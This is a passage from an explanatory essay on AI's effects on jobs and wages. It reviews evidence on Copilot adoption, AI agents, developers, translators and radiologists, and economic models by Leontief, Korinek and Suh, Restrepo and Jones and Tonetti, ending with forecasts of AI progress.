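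It is hard to attribute this to AI because, according to Kharazian, adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital. A start-up might raise $10 million, then buy AI subscriptions and hire 20 engineers in the same year. The investment would explain both the subscriptions and the hiring. Comparing heavy spenders with light spenders doesn't solve this, since firms with good prospects can afford to spend more. Raymond and Dillon found the same kind of selection among Copilot's early adopters, which had been hiring more each month before Copilot existed.

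Ramp also has something to gain, since it does better when its customers grow and spend more, and Kharazian advises business owners who have seen no benefit from AI to keep trying. SIEPR adds that Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms. The result is still useful evidence against the idea that firms that use AI heavily usually have shrinking staffs.

Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions during these years. AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves, spread later. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tracks their use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. It measures agent use as the share of traffic in which a model called on outside software. That share rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

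Researchers estimated how exposed each American listed company was to AI agents from how its share price moved in weeks when agent use grew quickly. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine. After Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.7 percent. There was no clear effect on senior positions, and advertised wages did not fall.

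Share prices reflect what investors believe, which may be wrong, and companies can advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people. The comparison also can't show whether less exposed companies advertised more jobs as a result. But the evidence extends into 2026 and is consistent with the payroll records.

Danish data are evidence against a large effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to government data. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out any effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. The findings were the same for intensive users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

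Humlum and Vestergaard report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the revised version of their paper, that employers reorganised tasks and added new ones, such as producing content with AI, checking its output and connecting it to other systems. AI users also moved into better-paid occupations, though too few did so to raise average earnings. The new tasks are a small-scale example of the reinstatement effect within existing jobs, which a count of new job titles would miss.

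The Danish and American results are hard to reconcile. The Danish comparison of workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't would miss a fall in hiring that affected both. The Danish figures also stop in 2024, before agents became common. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) found no meaningful displacement on average in Germany between 2017 and 2023, but nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT.

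Companies' layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. More of them now cite AI, but Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit the company hired too many people after the pandemic. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has had any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

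### Developers, translators and radiologists

AI can now do much of the work in all three occupations, but demand for workers in them has moved in different directions.

Among software developers, the harm so far has fallen mainly on junior engineers. At companies that adopted Copilot because of a contract review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. Junior hiring fell only in roles that consist largely of writing code, not in fields such as cybersecurity and systems engineering. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits went into the code-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced this to 52 percent. Companies also became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people who had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have advanced degrees.

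Experiments usually find that AI helps beginners most. Even so, a firm may need fewer junior engineers if a senior engineer with Copilot can do the routine coding she used to pass to them.

Overall demand for developers has not collapsed. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing in early 2026, though more slowly than before, and by July job advertisements for developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations, according to SIEPR. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, perhaps because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. Growing demand would fit OpenAI's estimate that demand for developers' work is among the most responsive to price. But companies write much of their software for themselves, so there is often no price to observe, and a recovery from the slump of 2022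 and 2023 would produce much the same pattern.

Freelance translators have done worse. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites research on online marketplaces that found demand fell 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or rose. The paper also cites research that found freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost both work and earnings.

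Stevens, who works for Ramp, followed firms that had bought work on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each one-dollar drop in spending on freelancers was associated with about three cents more spending on AI.

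Some of these firms would have stopped using freelancers anyway, since Stevens chose firms that were buying at the time. The marketplaces also sell many skills besides translation, and he doesn't measure total employment. Even so, a price cut of this size should lead people to translate far more text. Translators gain little from that growth, because clients who are satisfied with the machine's version don't need a translator.

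Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. Yet radiologists are scarce, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

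A backlog of work protects jobs even if prices don't fall. Suppose a hospital's radiologists can read 1,000 scans a week and doctors order 1,100. If AI makes the radiologists 10 percent faster, they can read all 1,100, and the hospital still needs all its radiologists. An ageing population also increases the number of scans ordered, however AI affects their price.

Radiologists also do work that the software doesn't do. They compare a scan with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report. A hospital can't treat a patient based on an unsigned report, whereas a business can paste a machine translation straight into an email. If hospitals and regulators began accepting unsigned reports, radiologists would be in a position much closer to that of freelance translators.

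## Could machines take over the new work as well?

Radiologists still have jobs because they do work that the software doesn't do. Similarly, higher sales and new spending create jobs only where people are still needed to make the extra output. New kinds of work raise the demand for labour only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Several economists have asked what happens if these conditions stop holding.

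### The comparison with horses

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1979) applied the usual measure of productivity to the horses that tractors replaced. Suppose a farm's harvest stays at 1,000 tons while the number of horses falls from 20 to two. Output per horse rises tenfold, even though the farmer is ceasing to need horses.

In 1982 the Nobel laureate Leontief gave a broader warning that computers were taking over office work, "performing first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks", and that human labour might not remain the main factor of production (Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss Leontief in 1982* (2016) reprints the passage). A year later he predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had.

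A farmer kept a horse as long as its work was worth more than its feed, which took about three acres of crops a year. Once tractors did the work more cheaply, rising food sales meant more work for tractors instead of horses. By 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85 percent, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Nothing like this has happened to people. American unemployment was above 10 percent in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared. Still, a few reassuring decades are weak evidence, because horses had them too. A 1915 tractor sales booklet promised that farmers would always keep some horses for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules, as the essay on horses recounts.

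When horses lost their field work, they had no new work to move into, whereas displaced farm workers moved into factories and offices. Whether workers end up like horses therefore depends on whether people or machines get the new tasks.

### New tasks that go straight to machines

Susskind calls the steady advance of machines into human work "task encroachment". He argues that machines can do work that requires judgement without thinking like people, contrary to what was once assumed. A review of his book on the news site UnHerd illustrates this with chess, where programs beat every grandmaster through computing power, without creativity or cunning. AI has since taken on other tasks that experts thought impossible to reduce to a routine, so he sees no fixed point at which encroachment must stop. In an interview with Susskind, Andy Fitch described a possible result in which technology would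 still create needs for labour, but machines would increasingly supply it.

In the earlier example of 100 equally valuable tasks, automation left people with 55, and five new tasks brought them back to 60. If machines do the new tasks more cheaply from the start, people still have only 55. If machines also take five more of the old tasks every decade, people have none left after 110 years. Until then, doubling sales still doubles the demand for the tasks people do, but afterwards it creates work only for machines.

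Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that machines might do new work from the first day because new jobs mostly recombine small mental steps that people have always performed. For example, a prompt engineer decides what result to aim for, writes an instruction, reads and judges the answer, and decides whether to try again. An AI system that has mastered each of these steps has little left to learn to do the new job.

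A system that does each step of a job fairly well may still fail at the whole job. If a job has ten steps and a system gets each right 95 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. This protects people's jobs as long as errors are common and expensive, but systems can become more reliable.

Autor and colleagues are more hopeful about new work. Citing a 2025 paper by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, they argue that a skill earns a good wage if buyers need it and few people have it. They think new work at first meets both conditions because hardly anyone knows how to do it. According to Imas's summary in *What will be scarce?*, the 2025 paper also explains why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others. Accounting software took over bookkeeping clerks' simpler tasks, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid,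 but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory software took over warehouse workers' harder tasks, so more people could do the job, and employment grew while wages fell.

These wages depend on how scarce a skill is among people. The pay premium for new job titles already seems to fade as more people learn the work. If an AI system learned the work, companies could run enough copies to meet demand, and the premium might vanish within months. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which human expertise loses all its economic value.

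### Comparative advantage and pay

Even if machines become better at everything, people can still have work. Suppose a machine can write 100 contracts or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one contract or cook one meal. The machine could write five contracts in the time it takes to cook a meal, but a person could write only one. If the person cooks one more meal and the machine cooks one fewer, together they produce four more contracts and the same number of meals. Economists say that people have a *comparative advantage* in cooking.

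In *Human Life in a Post AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen uses this principle to argue that AI will bring more leisure and no mass unemployment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind accepts the principle as one limit on machines taking over human work.

The principle doesn't guarantee that the work will pay well. If the machine rents for $200 an hour and cooks a meal for $10, before ingredients, a cook who makes one meal an hour can earn at most $10 an hour. If the machine's rent falls to $40, the cook can earn at most $2. Meals get cheaper too, so an hour's work still buys one meal, but the cook's housing may not get cheaper, because machines can't make more land. Autor and colleagues point out that a wage tied to the cost of a machine may be too low to live on.

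Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a similar result in a model where people build the AI. Workers whom AI can replace move to other tasks, but their wages fall as AI gets better and cheaper. In the model, AI helps people such as doctors and teachers, and their wages rise in line with the economy. The wages of the engineers who build AI rise faster. The model assumes that everybody keeps working, so it can't test whether displaced workers find jobs.

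Employers may also decide that hiring people is too much trouble. Patel argues that firms will organise production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. The economist Philip Trammell, whom he was interviewing, added that a person doing the last tenth of a job might lower the quality of the whole product or slow its production. A cook who is cheaper than the machine may still lose the job if she slows the kitchen down.

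### Tasks that hold back the rest

People could earn far more than a machine costs if the economy still needed them for tasks that machines couldn't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". In their model, extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another, so the scarcest task limits total output.

The table shows what happens if AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while people do the others as before. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks.

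| Share of spending that went on the newly free tasks | Total output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Output rises further if the people who used to do the free tasks move to the remaining tasks. Either way, nearly all spending shifts to the work that AI can't do, and the people who do it can become very well paid. The same thing happened to the island's teachers when garments became cheap.

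Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 depended on machines taking over additional tasks. If AI continues past patterns, they project that growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, they project that growth will explode, but not until around 2060, after machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

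These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they describe their numbers as preliminary. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

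The model also has a fixed list of tasks, and new inventions only add ways of doing them. It therefore supports the claim that old tasks will resist automation for a long time, but it is not evidence that new ones will.

Weak links also don't protect every worker. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. As machines improve, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

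### Buyers who want a person

Some buyers may want a human even when a machine does the work equally well. Imas argues that this makes workers different from horses, because farmers cared about the ploughed field and not about what pulled the plough. He uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the person is part of the product, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, which employ nearly 50 million Americans.

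He expects this sector to grow as automation makes other things cheaper and people richer. In 2022 the best-paid fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the worst-paid fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks recently reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas per shop after deciding that customers valued the hospitality.

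Imas and a colleague also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a print by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. This is evidence that people see an object as less special when AI makes it. It doesn't show that a patient would pay extra for a human nurse, especially if the machine gave better care. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child just because it lacked a human touch.

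Trammell objects that new technology keeps giving people other things to buy. Rich people have spent more on human performers than poor people have since at least the Dark Ages, and societies have become hundreds of times richer since then. Yet the share of income that people spend on performers is still close to zero, because they now buy cars, phones and much else that did not exist then. Imas replies that his claim is narrower. He says labour's share of income may well fall, but jobs that depend on human contact can still be a substantial part of the economy.

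Workers could earn more than before even with a small share of total income, if that income grows enough. If workers earn 60 of a total income of 100, and income then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10 percent, they earn 100, two-thirds more than before. If their share falls to 2 percent, they earn 20, two-thirds less than before. Nobody has measured how much buyers would pay for human involvement across many services, so it isn't yet clear which outcome is more likely.

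Laws and customs may also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and in their model enough of them can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Trammell thinks such rules are temporary, since political systems run by AI might outcompete the others.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh's main model ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do harder and harder ones as computers improve.

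Suppose there are 100 workers and 100 equally important tasks, and machines can do 90 of the tasks. If people do only the other ten, ten people work on each. With more than 900 machines, each automated task has more than ten machines, so people are scarcer and earn more than machines. With fewer than 900, employers gain by moving some people back to automated tasks, where they do the same work as a machine and earn the same. When machines can do 99 tasks, people earn more than machines only if there are more than 9,900 machines.

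Building more machines pushes wages up, but automating more tasks eventually pushes them down, so wages depend on which happens faster. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas, with the values they use in their simulations, to an economy where some tasks always remain for people.

| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for the remaining tasks to halve | Long-run wage growth per year |
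|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% |
| 9% | 8 years | 18% |
| 15% | 5 years | 6% |
| 18% or more | 4 years or less | None |

Up to a point, faster automation makes wages grow faster, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable. When automation exceeds 9 percent a year, investment can't keep up. Beyond 18 percent, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. These thresholds depend on how much people save and how productive machines are.

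If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much is invested. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a third simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly, but some can never be automated. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

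A government could slow automation to protect wages. Korinek and Suh find that if a government began doing this in the 14th year of the 20-year scenario, wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of its potential output.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates "bottleneck" work that growth requires, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. Once AI can do everything and computing power keeps growing, firms automate all the bottleneck work, because the fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing power would cost.

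No worker can then earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Total income keeps growing, so labour's share of it falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain can perform up to 10^18 operations a second and that computers could eventually perform 10^54. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all computing power.

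Yet Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages.

The two models differ less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, where people need only their own labour to produce as before. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already use a lot of machinery. By their figures, full automation cuts these workers' wages by about 64 percent and roughly triples the return on machines. Workers who set up a zone without AI would have to pay that higher price for their tools, so they could not earn their old wages.

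In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can recover and keep rising if AI also speeds up invention, but if land or minerals limit production, wages eventually fall even when automation is gradual. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee for wages fails if people and AI compete for such resources, though he thinks that income from work and land together would still rise.

### How fast is AI improving?

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its newest model succeeded on 41.3 percent.

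The share of projects that AI failed therefore fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent in 13 months. If the tasks that only people can do disappeared at that pace across the whole economy, they would halve in about a year and a half. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages stop growing at a much slower pace, when these tasks halve every four years. But freelance projects done on a computer are among the easiest work to hand to AI. They include no nursing or plumbing, and clients still have to check which results are good. The index is strong evidence that AI can do more and more of this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how quickly firms give that work to AI.

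The speed of automation also depends on what limits it. In Restrepo's analysis, if computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If good algorithms are scarce instead, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and people with a particular skill can suddenly lose much of their pay when AI becomes able to do the last task that needed it.

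Forecasts of when AI will be able to do everything vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who was wrong about radiologists, said in May 2023 that it might take 5 to 20 years, that is, between 2028 and 2043. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

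These forecasts describe slightly different events, and a job that could be automated may not actually be automated. Still, somebody who is 30 in 2026 would be about 32 on the earlier date and 44 on the later one, with decades of working life left either way.
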